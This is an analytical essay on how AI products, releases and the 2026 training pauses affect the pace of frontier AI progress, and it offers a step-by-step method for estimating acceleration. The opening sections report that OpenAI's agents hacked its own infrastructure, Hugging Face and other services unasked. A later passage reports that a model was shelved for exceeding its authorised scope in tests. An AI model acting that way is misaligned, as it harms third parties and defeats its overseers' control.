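If developers catch up quickly after a pause, short changes in the pace of training, including any speedup from a launch, make little difference in the long run.

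On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The agents had also hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI shut down the system that runs code during training and then restored it with tight restrictions. In September, OpenAI again stopped work on its most capable models after another model got limited internet access.

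| Work at OpenAI | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stopped for two weeks after the July discovery |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Customer products and other research | Continued through the August restrictions |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Stopped again for 11 days, until 1 October |

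These dates come mostly from OpenAI. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the restart in August. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement on the second pause.

During the first pause, OpenAI moved many of the chips to other work. On 7 August, it further restricted its unreleased Astra model because the model might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the next week, OpenAI gave Astra-class models 59.2% fewer chips for reinforcement learning and other models 17.2% more. The increase offset about 85% of the reduction.

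These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of these chips, and that total use fell by only about 2%. Some of the work on other models may have been useful for Astra later, and some may only have kept the chips in use. OpenAI says researchers found other uses for computing power they could no longer use for restricted work. A pause that covers one model therefore delays the field by less than its length suggests, even before counting any catching up afterward.

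A developer is also likely to catch up somewhat after a pause, because new chips keep arriving. Suppose its computing power quadruples every year and it postpones a 90-day training run by two weeks. When the run starts, the developer has about 5% more chips. If it can use all of them, the run takes 85 days and regains about five of the 14 lost days, or roughly a third. A longer run would regain more. The developer can catch up this way only because it had already ordered the chips, and it doesn't recover any hours that chips sat idle during the pause.

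The permanent safeguards might slow progress more than the two stoppages did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the inference it covers. At the same fourfold annual growth, 20% is about seven weeks of progress for that part of the work, while the stoppages together lasted less than four weeks. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't say how long the delays were.

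### Whether progress caught up

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large run. That run was for later versions of Astra, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI recovered in six days. Astra itself had used more than 100,000 GPUs and OpenAI's largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI says the safety work delayed Astra's own development and release.

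Whether Astra was a big advance depends on the test. It did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but Willison noted that the two models had the same score at Astra's launch on a general index by the company Artificial Analysis. No test can measure how good Astra would have been without the delay.

The pauses are also too short to show up in long-run trends. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains about half a point on Epoch AI's index in two weeks and about one point in the 25 days of the two stoppages. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the leading model in Epoch AI's data from the start of September, is more than six points wide, so the index wouldn't show the delay even if OpenAI had regained none of the lost time. A pause would have to delay the whole frontier by about three months before the loss was clearly larger than the error in a single score.

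Rivals also kept working. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, four days after OpenAI's discovery, and it scored slightly higher than Sol on Epoch AI's index. One company's pause may therefore mostly change which company is ahead.

Anthropic also stopped its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so they arrived during or soon after that pause. The partial pause didn't halt Anthropic's training. The company finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

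METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic includes these unreleased models. Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 documentation, before METR added the newer results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR gets only 1.4 when it includes models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models.

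Fast improvement after a pause could mean that Anthropic made up the lost time. It could also mean that progress was speeding up anyway and would have been faster still without the pause. To tell these apart, outsiders would need to compare the actual results with Anthropic's training schedule and expected scores from before the pause, which they can't do because of Anthropic's redactions.

Someone who follows only released models could also miss a change in the pace of progress for months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that much harder to believe.

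On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed frontier training at the start of the month (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). There are therefore only a few weeks of training in which to look for signs that it is making up for lost time. METR found no sign at Anthropic of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and has little confidence in this conclusion. If METR is right, any slowdown that offsets today's faster progress is at least a year away.

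## What experts estimate and how developers have decided

ChatGPT's launch and the pauses of 2026 don't show how much one product speeds up frontier AI progress, so people deciding whether to fund, build or release something rely partly on judgement, their own or other people's.

### Thirty answers about measuring AI

In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra wanted to start two grant programmes at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work. One would fund benchmarks that test language-model agents on difficult real-world tasks, and the other would fund work on the models' real-world capabilities and impacts more broadly (Cotra 2023, *Two New Requests for Proposals*). She expected this work to bring superhuman AI sooner, because good measurements might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or help researchers improve their designs faster. But she thought the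 benefits were larger, because measurements could convince people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and would make it possible to tie precautions to what models can do.

Cotra worried about the unilateralist's curse. If ten people could each take a risky step and nine of them think it harmful, the tenth can still take it, so the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic. To check that she wasn't that person, she wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for years on reducing existential risk from AI. Her *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* gives the answers of the 30 who replied.

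| Considered view of the grants | People |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first reactions were less favourable. Sixteen liked the idea at once, and 11 of the other 14 felt torn. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the grants, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour and 18 against.

Cotra told everyone she surveyed that she expected the grants to speed up AI to some extent. Her main question was whether the programme would be good or bad overall, leaving aside better uses of the money, so the answers don't measure how much the grants would speed up AI. They also don't translate into probabilities, because respondents rated their confidence relative to how sure they usually are about AI strategy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, chose the firmest positive option but added that he wasn't confident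 the grants were net-positive.

Nate Soares of MIRI had "no idea". He saw a good chance that tests would miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security, and he knew of no workable plan for what to do once tests found dangerous capabilities. He would rather have put the effort into hard limits on capabilities and alternatives to the current approach. His objection is mainly that the benefits might not exist, and it has little to do with acceleration. It also applies to products, because a product that shows people what AI can do makes them safer only if somebody acts on what they see.

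Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, leaned positive on the grants, but he said it depended on how much research into frontier agents they would pay for or encourage. He thought a $5 million run that trained frontier models on many game environments would be bad, and that fine-tuning for less than about $1 million was probably good. Measurement is hard to separate from building agents, though. Max Nadeau, presenting the grants at a webinar, said that people who construct a benchmark often put some effort into building a capable agent to run on it, according to a forum post republished by The Nonlinear Library. He expected most of the effort to go into measuring.

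The survey shows that Cotra wasn't an outlier among the people she consulted, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of any acceleration. The respondents had no measurements that other people lacked, and many knew each other's arguments, so their agreement counts for less than 30 independent estimates would.

It also doesn't carry over to products, because the respondents were judging grants that would produce public knowledge about AI. A contract-review product produces very little such knowledge and much more revenue, so someone could consistently approve of the grants and disapprove of the product.

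Nobody seems to have asked a comparable group about products or deployment since. The closest thing is a public petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by 28 July 2026, 267 of them anonymously (akrolsmir, 2026). Only supporters sign a petition, so the count doesn't show what share of employees agree, and it is even weaker evidence of how far they blame products for the pace of AI progress.

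### Six decisions

Developers' decisions about their own models are better evidence of what they believe, at least when those decisions require a sacrifice. The table lists six decisions and the reasons the developers gave.

| Decision | Main reason given | Did the developer give faster AI progress as a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps the first Claude for research, 2022 | Safety research first | Yes, by implication |
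| OpenAI releases stronger models step by step, 2023 | Time for society to adapt | Yes, on both sides |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Cyberattacks | No |
| OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Cyberattacks | Not as the main reason |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | The model overstepped its limits in tests | None reported |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, 2026 | Security and alignment | Partly |

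### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) mentions this while explaining that the company publishes little of its capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up capabilities. Anthropic says it also tries to be careful about demonstrating what frontier models can do. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude, because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available AI had narrowed.

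Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in mid-2022 is the clearest case of a developer holding back a product partly to avoid acceleration. An impressive chatbot at that time might have started a rush, while a similar one released after ChatGPT would add little to the rush already under way. If Claude would have had the same effect as ChatGPT, Anthropic's restraint delayed the rush by about half a year. Anthropic also gave up the chance to be first.

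An obvious weakness of the rule is that every developer can use its rivals' releases to justify its own. Once a rival has released something similar, no single release seems to matter much, even if all of them together matter a lot.

It also only restrains a developer that is willing to stay behind. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a reader noted that a "smaller" gap seems to mean Claude was still slightly ahead. The reader had recently heard from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to be near the front, but not at the very front, to avoid accelerating a race. That description no longer fit Anthropic by July 2026, when its best public model scored slightly higher than OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index.

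### OpenAI's argument from overhang

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, defends releasing stronger and stronger models. Its main argument, which doesn't depend on any overhang, is that people and institutions adjust better to gradual change and that OpenAI learns from seeing its models in use.

In a passage reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI says that many of its staff thought it would be safest for AGI, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, to come soon and then improve slowly. They thought an early arrival made slow improvement more likely because there would be "less of a compute overhang". This argument about timing supports building a product only if the product brings AGI forward without also adding to the hardware that exists when AGI arrives.

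OpenAI also said it would change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms, including speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits. It thought the most advanced developers might one day need to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models.

The overhang argument was more plausible in early 2023 than it is now. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), published in the newsletter Second Thoughts, points out that before ChatGPT, manufacturers already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and that chip factories could easily switch to new designs. It says the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. That would take roughly fivefold growth every year, about twice the latest rate from Epoch AI, so the figure may be too high. But chip production clearly had a lot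 of slack, and developers have since used up much of it.

Altman then set out to raise money for chip factories. Commenters on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* put the plan at $7 trillion and argued at length about whether it contradicted what OpenAI had said.

One commenter defended the plan, arguing that if spending and chips grow steadily, AI stays close to what the hardware allows, which leaves no room for a sudden leap. He added that the first AGI would appear in a world where slightly weaker systems were already doing most of the profitable things it might have done.

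His opponent answered with two thought experiments. If the next century of technical progress happened overnight, AGI would arrive tomorrow, and very suddenly. If everybody on Earth slept for twenty years, AGI would arrive twenty years later and just as suddenly as before. So acceleration can't always make the change gentler, nor can delay always make it more abrupt. The change becomes gentler only if people speed up everything except what is holding AI back. Most people who expect AGI from current methods think that is largely chips, so they should want chip factories to come last.

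Christiano's rule that clawbacks average zero leads to the same conclusion. The defender eventually conceded that he might have got carried away with the idea.

An engineer who works on AI chips had a better defence. He said that developers can find problems as they scale up if chips go straight into AI data centres, but that someone could use a stockpile built up for other purposes all at once. In his example, investors ignore AI for twenty years while computing becomes 256 times cheaper, and a $7 trillion project then costs $27 billion. He also thought that chips specialised for today's models probably couldn't run a very different and more powerful kind of AI. His opponent replied that more factories would still produce more chips capable of running a new algorithm.

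The engineer's argument supports using chips that will exist anyway, but Altman planned to build more factories. The post's author later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025.

### Models held back in 2026

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*. The partners were supposed to repair important software before others could attack it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that the model could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that a public release would have let anyone with a credit card use them. He relied on Anthropic's account, but thought the public demonstrations and the cooperation of so many large companies made it credible.

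Amodei later said that he had planned a wide release of Mythos for February but delayed it four months to build safeguards, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). He worried that a rival could train its own model on Claude's answers, a process called distillation, and that the copy would inherit dangerous abilities without the safeguards. The commercial threat from distillation didn't worry him much. His stated reason for the delay was therefore misuse, not the pace of frontier research. Big Technology raises the possibility that talk of danger can cover for a shortage of chips. Anthropic was short of chips that spring, so both reasons may have applied.

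OpenAI restricted Astra for a similar reason, its possible skill at hacking. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Unlike the hacking concern, this is a problem of alignment and control that would exist even if no customer misused the model.

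It isn't clear that any of these decisions slowed the frontier. A developer's own researchers can still use a model that it withholds from customers, and Anthropic's staff reported large productivity gains from Mythos Preview. Withholding a model also leaves more chips for experiments, at least until the lost revenue starts to matter. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk made the same distinction in September, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

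Holding models back may slow the companies behind the leader more than the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans' work. They learn by distilling released models, studying published techniques and seeing which ideas work. If this saves them about six months, and American developers held back each model for six months longer, the gap between the best models might hardly change. ChinaTalk doesn't count such delays as pacing, because capabilities inside the American companies would grow as fast as before.

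As OpenAI described in 2023, a long delay would also mean that the public sees nothing for a while and then gets several months of progress at once. Step-by-step release was supposed to prevent that kind of abrupt change.

### What Amodei means by pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must improve their models more slowly. Two things convinced him: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anybody asking them to. By pacing, he means that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm it, not that companies should halt training.

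Commercial deployment plays a small part in Amodei's argument. He writes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he names AI research by AI as the main cause of the speed-up. His three steps are to place outside evaluators inside companies, to coordinate among companies in democratic countries, and to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. None of these steps requires a company to sell less, so a contract reviewer that runs on Claude is compatible with all of them. He also says that a coordinated plan would give developers time without sacrificing their commercial advantage.

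Part of Amodei's argument still applies to products. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce those risks. Christiano said in 2023 that later months would be worth about twice as much as months at that time. If Amodei is right, those more valuable months have arrived. A month in 2028 may then be worth no more than a month today, which puts *v* near 1. At that value, acceleration is a net loss unless all the lost time is regained later, so the same product would be harder to defend in 2026 than in 2023.

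At first, Anthropic did not commit to slowing down alone. The only step it took by itself was to let outsiders watch, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) noted. In November it went further. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had already postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. It had also adopted a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it would not use that model to make future models more capable. Amodei proposes legislation that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

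The 14-day rule applies to research but not to sales, which fits his view of where the acceleration comes from. Its direct effect is probably small. If a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the previous one, they lose about three days of work by going without it for 14 days (14 × 0.2). With a 90-day wait, they would lose 18 days of work.

Amodei also admits a tension in Anthropic's strategy. The company hopes rivals will copy its safety practices, and they copy a leader more readily, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". This is about as direct as any developer has been in 2026 about its own effect on the pace of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a poor trade. He argues that Anthropic's lead pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he considers even the best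 current practices woefully inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

### Whom the arguments suit

A developer earns more if it releases its models, so it has a reason to find arguments for release convincing. In *Anthropic*, the writer Matuschak complained that *Core views on AI safety* never discusses the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders and staff, all of which favour acceleration. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared OpenAI's statement to an imagined ExxonMobil promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

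Developers' incentives don't always favour speed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed regulating the pace. A leading company might profit from rules that keep its competitors behind it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, made a similar complaint, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that rules suited to companies that can afford many lawyers let incumbents shut out newcomers. As a start-up founder, he has his own interest in avoiding such rules.

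None of this shows that the arguments are wrong, but it affects how much a developer's endorsement adds to them. Decisions that put a developer at a disadvantage deserve more weight. Anthropic gave up an early launch in 2022, and Amodei said in October 2026 that the Mythos delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. OpenAI's overhang argument, by contrast, supported what the company already wanted to do.

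The training delay is harder to judge. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts, and that Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 all came out that autumn. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, which it said might let competitors catch up. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even this critic believes the schedule changed in some way. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of whether investors thought the delay would hurt the company.

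### Ought and Elicit

Companies that build on other people's models have published much less about acceleration, although they provide much of developers' revenue. In 2025 Amodei said that most of Anthropic's revenue came through its programming interface, or from companies that used its models in their own products (Big Technology, *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, 2025).

Ought, a non-profit research lab, did explain why it built the research assistant Elicit, which ran partly on models rented from OpenAI. It thought that building products was one of the best ways to influence AI safety. *Ought's theory of change* distinguishes outcome-based systems, which learn from whether their final results were good, from process-based systems, which break a task into steps that people can understand and supervise. Nobody can check the results in time for questions about the distant future, so Ought wanted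 to build Elicit out of supervised steps. It hoped this would make AI better at careful reasoning in particular, which it called "differential capabilities".

In a comment collected with *My notes for managees at Ought*, Ought's founder also wrote that he wanted less careful people to use the product, because they would notice more unintended consequences with it than without it.

Both reasons are about the kind of AI that gets built and what people do with it. They don't include an estimate of how much Elicit's payments to OpenAI, or the techniques Ought published, would speed up frontier models. A builder could decide that better reasoning is worth some acceleration, but would need at least rough estimates of the benefit and the acceleration.

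It is also hard to separate work that makes reasoning safer from work that makes it more capable. Supervising a system's reasoning steps may make it easier to oversee, but it can also make the system better at the task, as the step-by-step checker did for maths, and any frontier developer can use the method.

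## How a developer can weigh a decision to integrate or deploy

A software company can use five steps to estimate how much its contract reviewer would speed up frontier AI and to identify which of its assumptions matter. The estimate will be rough, because nobody can tell the company the exact size of the effect.

1. Name the channel. The product might bring revenue to an AI developer, push rivals to hurry, supply usage data, help AI researchers work faster or reveal a technique.
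2. Estimate how many days of frontier progress this would add if nobody else did anything similar. Call the answer *A*.
3. Estimate *r*, the share of *A* that other people would have caused anyway.
4. Judge whether the work uses up slack that people would otherwise use later, or leads them to build more chips. This sets the clawback *c*.
5. Compare the result with the product's benefits and its other risks.

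If a later day is worth *v* present days, the first four steps give a total, in present days, of

*A* × (1 − *r*) × (*cv* − 1).

Step 2 is hard, but simple arithmetic helps. If something makes frontier research 1% faster for 100 days, it adds about one day of progress. By the estimate used earlier, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If computing power makes up the rest, 3% more computing power makes research about 2% faster, while a 3% gain in researchers' productivity makes it about 1% faster.

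A developer can also ask what would follow if every similar firm had the same effect. Christiano complains in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that the causes people blame for acceleration often seem to explain far more than 100% of the variation in the pace of progress. A model developer that earns $65 billion a year could have 6,500 customers who each spend $10 million. If each customer brought the frontier forward by a day every year, together they would bring it forward by almost 18 years every year. Even if customers caused all progress, each would account for an average of only 81 minutes of progress a year.

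### Would somebody else do it anyway?

Picking a high *r* is the easiest way to get a small answer. People who build AI products often say, often correctly, that somebody else would have built them, but this can mean several things. A rival might sell the same product on the same model, which leaves the frontier developer's revenue unchanged. The rival might use another frontier developer's model, which changes who gets the money but perhaps not the pace of frontier progress. Or the rival might launch six months later, in which case the first company has caused six months of extra revenue.

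*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls this a dangerous argument. Conjecture points out that markets become efficient only when many well-informed people compete hard, and that few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning and they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT. An idea that seems obvious to one of them may not occur to the others for some time. Conjecture also objects that if every safety researcher reasoned this way, their small accelerations would quickly add up.

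The first objection was stronger in early 2023 than it is now, because thousands of companies now build on frontier models, and one of them will probably soon build any product that law firms would obviously pay for. The objection still applies to unusual research ideas, which only a few people may be able to come up with.

Christiano thought that without his work on RLHF, John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, would still have used RLHF or something equally good. His critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stopped if somebody had convinced him that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. The critic wanted to see examples of RLHF teams at organisations with no such ties to Christiano.

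When you estimate *r*, you can't count on a competitor to replace you if you have good reasons to give up the project and they would give it up for the same reasons.

The substitute may also be worse. Soon afterwards, Microsoft released its Bing chatbot. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and it behaved so erratically that the critic called it economically unviable. Others blamed its behavior on poor training data. If the critic was right, people who said another method would have worked had set *r* too high.

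The answer to the objection that individual effects add up depends on who is deciding. Suppose ten companies sell contract reviewers that run on the same AI developer's model, and law firms will spend a total of $100 million a year on them. If one company drops out, the other nine take over its customers and the AI developer loses nothing. If all ten drop out, the whole $100 million in spending disappears. Each company is therefore right to estimate its own effect as zero, even though the ten have a large combined effect.

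A company whose choice nobody will copy should use the first number. A trade body writing a rule for all ten should use the second, as should a community of safety researchers deciding what its members may work on. Conjecture was addressing such a community, so its objection is stronger there than it would be against a single start-up.

One commenter replied that replaceability is only a reason to think the harm is small, so nobody could use it to justify work whose sole purpose is to speed up AI. Conjecture's objections also concern the size of the harm. If a company lowers *r* from 0.95 to 0.8 because of them, its estimate of the harm quadruples, and it still has to compare that harm with the product's benefits.

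### Do customers who want stable models slow developers down?

If integrators' wish for stable models slows developers down, as some people who defend integration argue, *A* could be negative.

Customers' reactions to a model's retirement are a good test of this, because software that calls a retired model stops working. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for changes that moved open-source projects off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. After a correction for false matches, about 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, and the median change came 39 days late. A late change doesn't always mean that a product broke, since only 40% of a checked sample of late changes were repairs to a working product.

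Customers who want stability can pressure a developer mainly by leaving, but few did. In 8% of the changes that named a new model, the project moved to a different company, and in another 16% it added a second company's model alongside the first. Projects that reported a failure were no more likely to move than the rest.

Staying was usually easy. Kim found that 78% of the projects only sent prompts to a model and needed a median of six new lines of code. The 2% with a fine-tuned model needed nearly 700.

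Kim also cites trackers reporting that a model's usual life has shrunk from 18–24 months to 6–12 months. Integration grew enormously over the same period, so if customers' wish for stability had much influence, we would expect models to last longer. But the evidence comes from public code and includes many small projects with no bargaining power. A bank with a large contract may be able to keep an old model running for years.

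Even then, the developer can often give customers what they want without slowing its research. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would shut down one of its programming interfaces, 13% of the changes were late. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice that it would shut down models, 89% were late. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because replacing an interface means rewriting code and may encourage people to plan. But a longer notice period takes few resources, and the developer can train new models while it runs.

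ChatGPT's users put up the strongest public resistance to a model's retirement. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after protests. It retired the model again on 13 February 2026, 190 days after GPT-5's launch. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) analysed 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. People wrote about relationships and habits they had formed over long use, and doubted that the newer models were adequate replacements. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users also complained about the new model's colder personality.

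By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates how many people liked it, because most users stay with the default. The company says feedback from GPT-4o's users shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so the protest changed the new models without stopping OpenAI from releasing them. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available to programmers at the time, and let business customers use it in their custom chatbots until April.

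Similarly, usage data from OpenRouter, a service that makes it easy to switch models, show that older models often keep their users after a new release. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* presents this finding as somewhat surprising. Some new models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, grew fast while taking few users from others, so they may have attracted new demand. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found frequent turnover among the leading models, although most firms concentrated their use on one.

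This loyalty may speed up frontier progress, contrary to the stability argument. *State of AI* (2026) concludes from OpenRouter's data that the first model to solve a real problem wins users who then build their work around it and stay. If so, customers' attachment to old models makes it more profitable for each developer to hurry its next model and solve a problem before its rivals do. It therefore seems unwise to use that attachment as a reason to set *A* below zero.

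### Four cases

The table applies the steps to four decisions. The third column gives *A* × (1 − *r*), the extra progress before any clawback. Inputs are illustrative unless the text gives a source.

| Decision | Main channel | Frontier brought forward | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm spends $10 million a year on a model | Revenue | 11 minutes per year of spending | Where the money would have gone otherwise |
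| A team publishes a general agent scaffold | Published technique | 7 hours | How soon somebody else would publish one as good |
| A laboratory sells a new model three months earlier | Revenue | 3.5 to 6 days | How much extra revenue the model earns |
| A safety group builds a research tool | Tools for AI research | 6 hours per year of use | How many frontier researchers use it |

**The firm.** If the model's maker earns $65 billion a year, the firm provides about 0.015% of its revenue. If the maker would otherwise have 0.015% less computing power for research, the firm's spending makes research 0.01% faster, or 54 minutes a year. That is probably too high, because the maker isn't the only frontier developer and money isn't always what limits its research. If 80% of the firm's spending would have gone to frontier models anyway, through competitors' products, the speedup falls to 11 minutes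 a year, and at 95% it falls to under three.

Eleven minutes is a small loss, but it affects everyone in the world. If an extra year lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point, as in the earlier illustration, eleven minutes change the risk by about one in five million, or some 1,600 lives in expectation among eight billion people. Whether bringing the frontier forward by that much is a net loss depends on the other inputs. With a clawback of 0.2 and later time worth double, the net loss is exactly zero for someone who counts only people alive today, because faster progress would also save some of the people who would otherwise die waiting for safe superintelligence. For someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival, the balance is −0.52, as worked out earlier, so bringing the frontier forward by 11 minutes is equivalent to losing about six minutes.

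The 1,600 figure depends entirely on an invented percentage point, so it isn't a forecast. Still, it shows that being small doesn't in itself excuse a firm, because the benefits of a $10 million product are also small on a world scale, and the harm per dollar is about the same for a customer a hundred times as big. The decision depends on whether the firm's product does unusually much good for each dollar it sends to the model's maker.

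Suppose the scaffold makes researchers at frontier developers 1% more productive, and that somebody else would have published an equivalent in three months. Research would go about 0.3% faster for those three months, which would leave it seven hours further ahead. The gain would be 14 minutes if researchers became only 0.1% more productive and an equivalent would have appeared in a month, or six days if they became 5% more productive and nobody else would have found it for a year.

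A coding scaffold is more likely to fall at the low end. METR found that commercial scaffolds did no better than its own simple ones, and frontier developers already have their own. Christiano notes that several people independently built tools like LangChain and AutoGPT, two early agent frameworks, before agents worked well in practice. A scaffold that does something new in a neglected field could have a much larger effect on what models can do there, though not necessarily on AI research.

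If the clawback is 0.5 and later time is worth double, which are Christiano's central guesses, the seven hours cause no net loss. The decision then depends on whether agents built this way make AI safer, and he thinks they do. A scaffold splits a task into steps that people can understand, and the model takes each step by predicting what a person would approve of. Developers could also reach a given level of usefulness with weaker models, which he thinks are less likely to deceive people.

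One critic expected developers to rely more on end-to-end reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results without prescribing how to reach them. Developers have since used a lot of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. The critic therefore seems to have been largely right, which weakens this part of the case for publishing.

The team can decide separately whether to publish what its agents can do. Christiano's wild guess was that the benefits of sharing such information are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the acceleration. People outside the field learn the most from it, while those pushing progress hardest already have a good sense of what their models can do. The team can get much of this benefit by publishing its test results but not the scaffold.

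Suppose a laboratory that earns $65 billion a year expects a new model to raise its revenue by a tenth. If it holds the model back for three months, it gives up about $1.6 billion in sales. If it had a tenth less computing power for research over three months, it would lose about six days of progress.

Holding the model back also frees the chips that would have served it to customers. On Anthropic's figures, those chips are worth 15 cents per dollar of sales, while research would have received 36 cents. The freed chips therefore offset about 40% of the loss, leaving a delay of 3.5 days. Research may even go faster for a while, because the lost money would mostly have paid for chips that arrive later.

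Meanwhile, the laboratory's own researchers can use the model. At the 20% speed-up assumed earlier, they gain 18 days of research progress over those three months. A laboratory that wants to slow the frontier would therefore do better to withhold the model from its own researchers than from its customers, unless the model speeds up research by less than 4% to 7%.

How much a release speeds up frontier progress could depend on how close rivals are. It mostly helps rivals who are six months behind catch up, but rivals who are level with the developer may learn something from it that moves the frontier. For a model that can break into widely used software, though, a few days of acceleration matter less than who gets to use the model and what they do with it.

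**The safety group.** Suppose the tool makes its users 10% more productive, and 200 of the world's 1,000 safety researchers use it. The safety field then gets 2% more done, or about seven extra days of work a year. If 200 of 10,000 researchers at frontier developers also use it, frontier research goes 0.07% faster and gains six hours a year.

Measured in days, the harm is about 3% of the benefit. A commenter on Conjecture's post had made a similar comparison for safety research in general and put the harm at 1% to 10% of the benefit, with 1% more likely after further corrections. The commenter added that ruling out 30% of safety topics to avoid this harm would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting all safety work by 30%.

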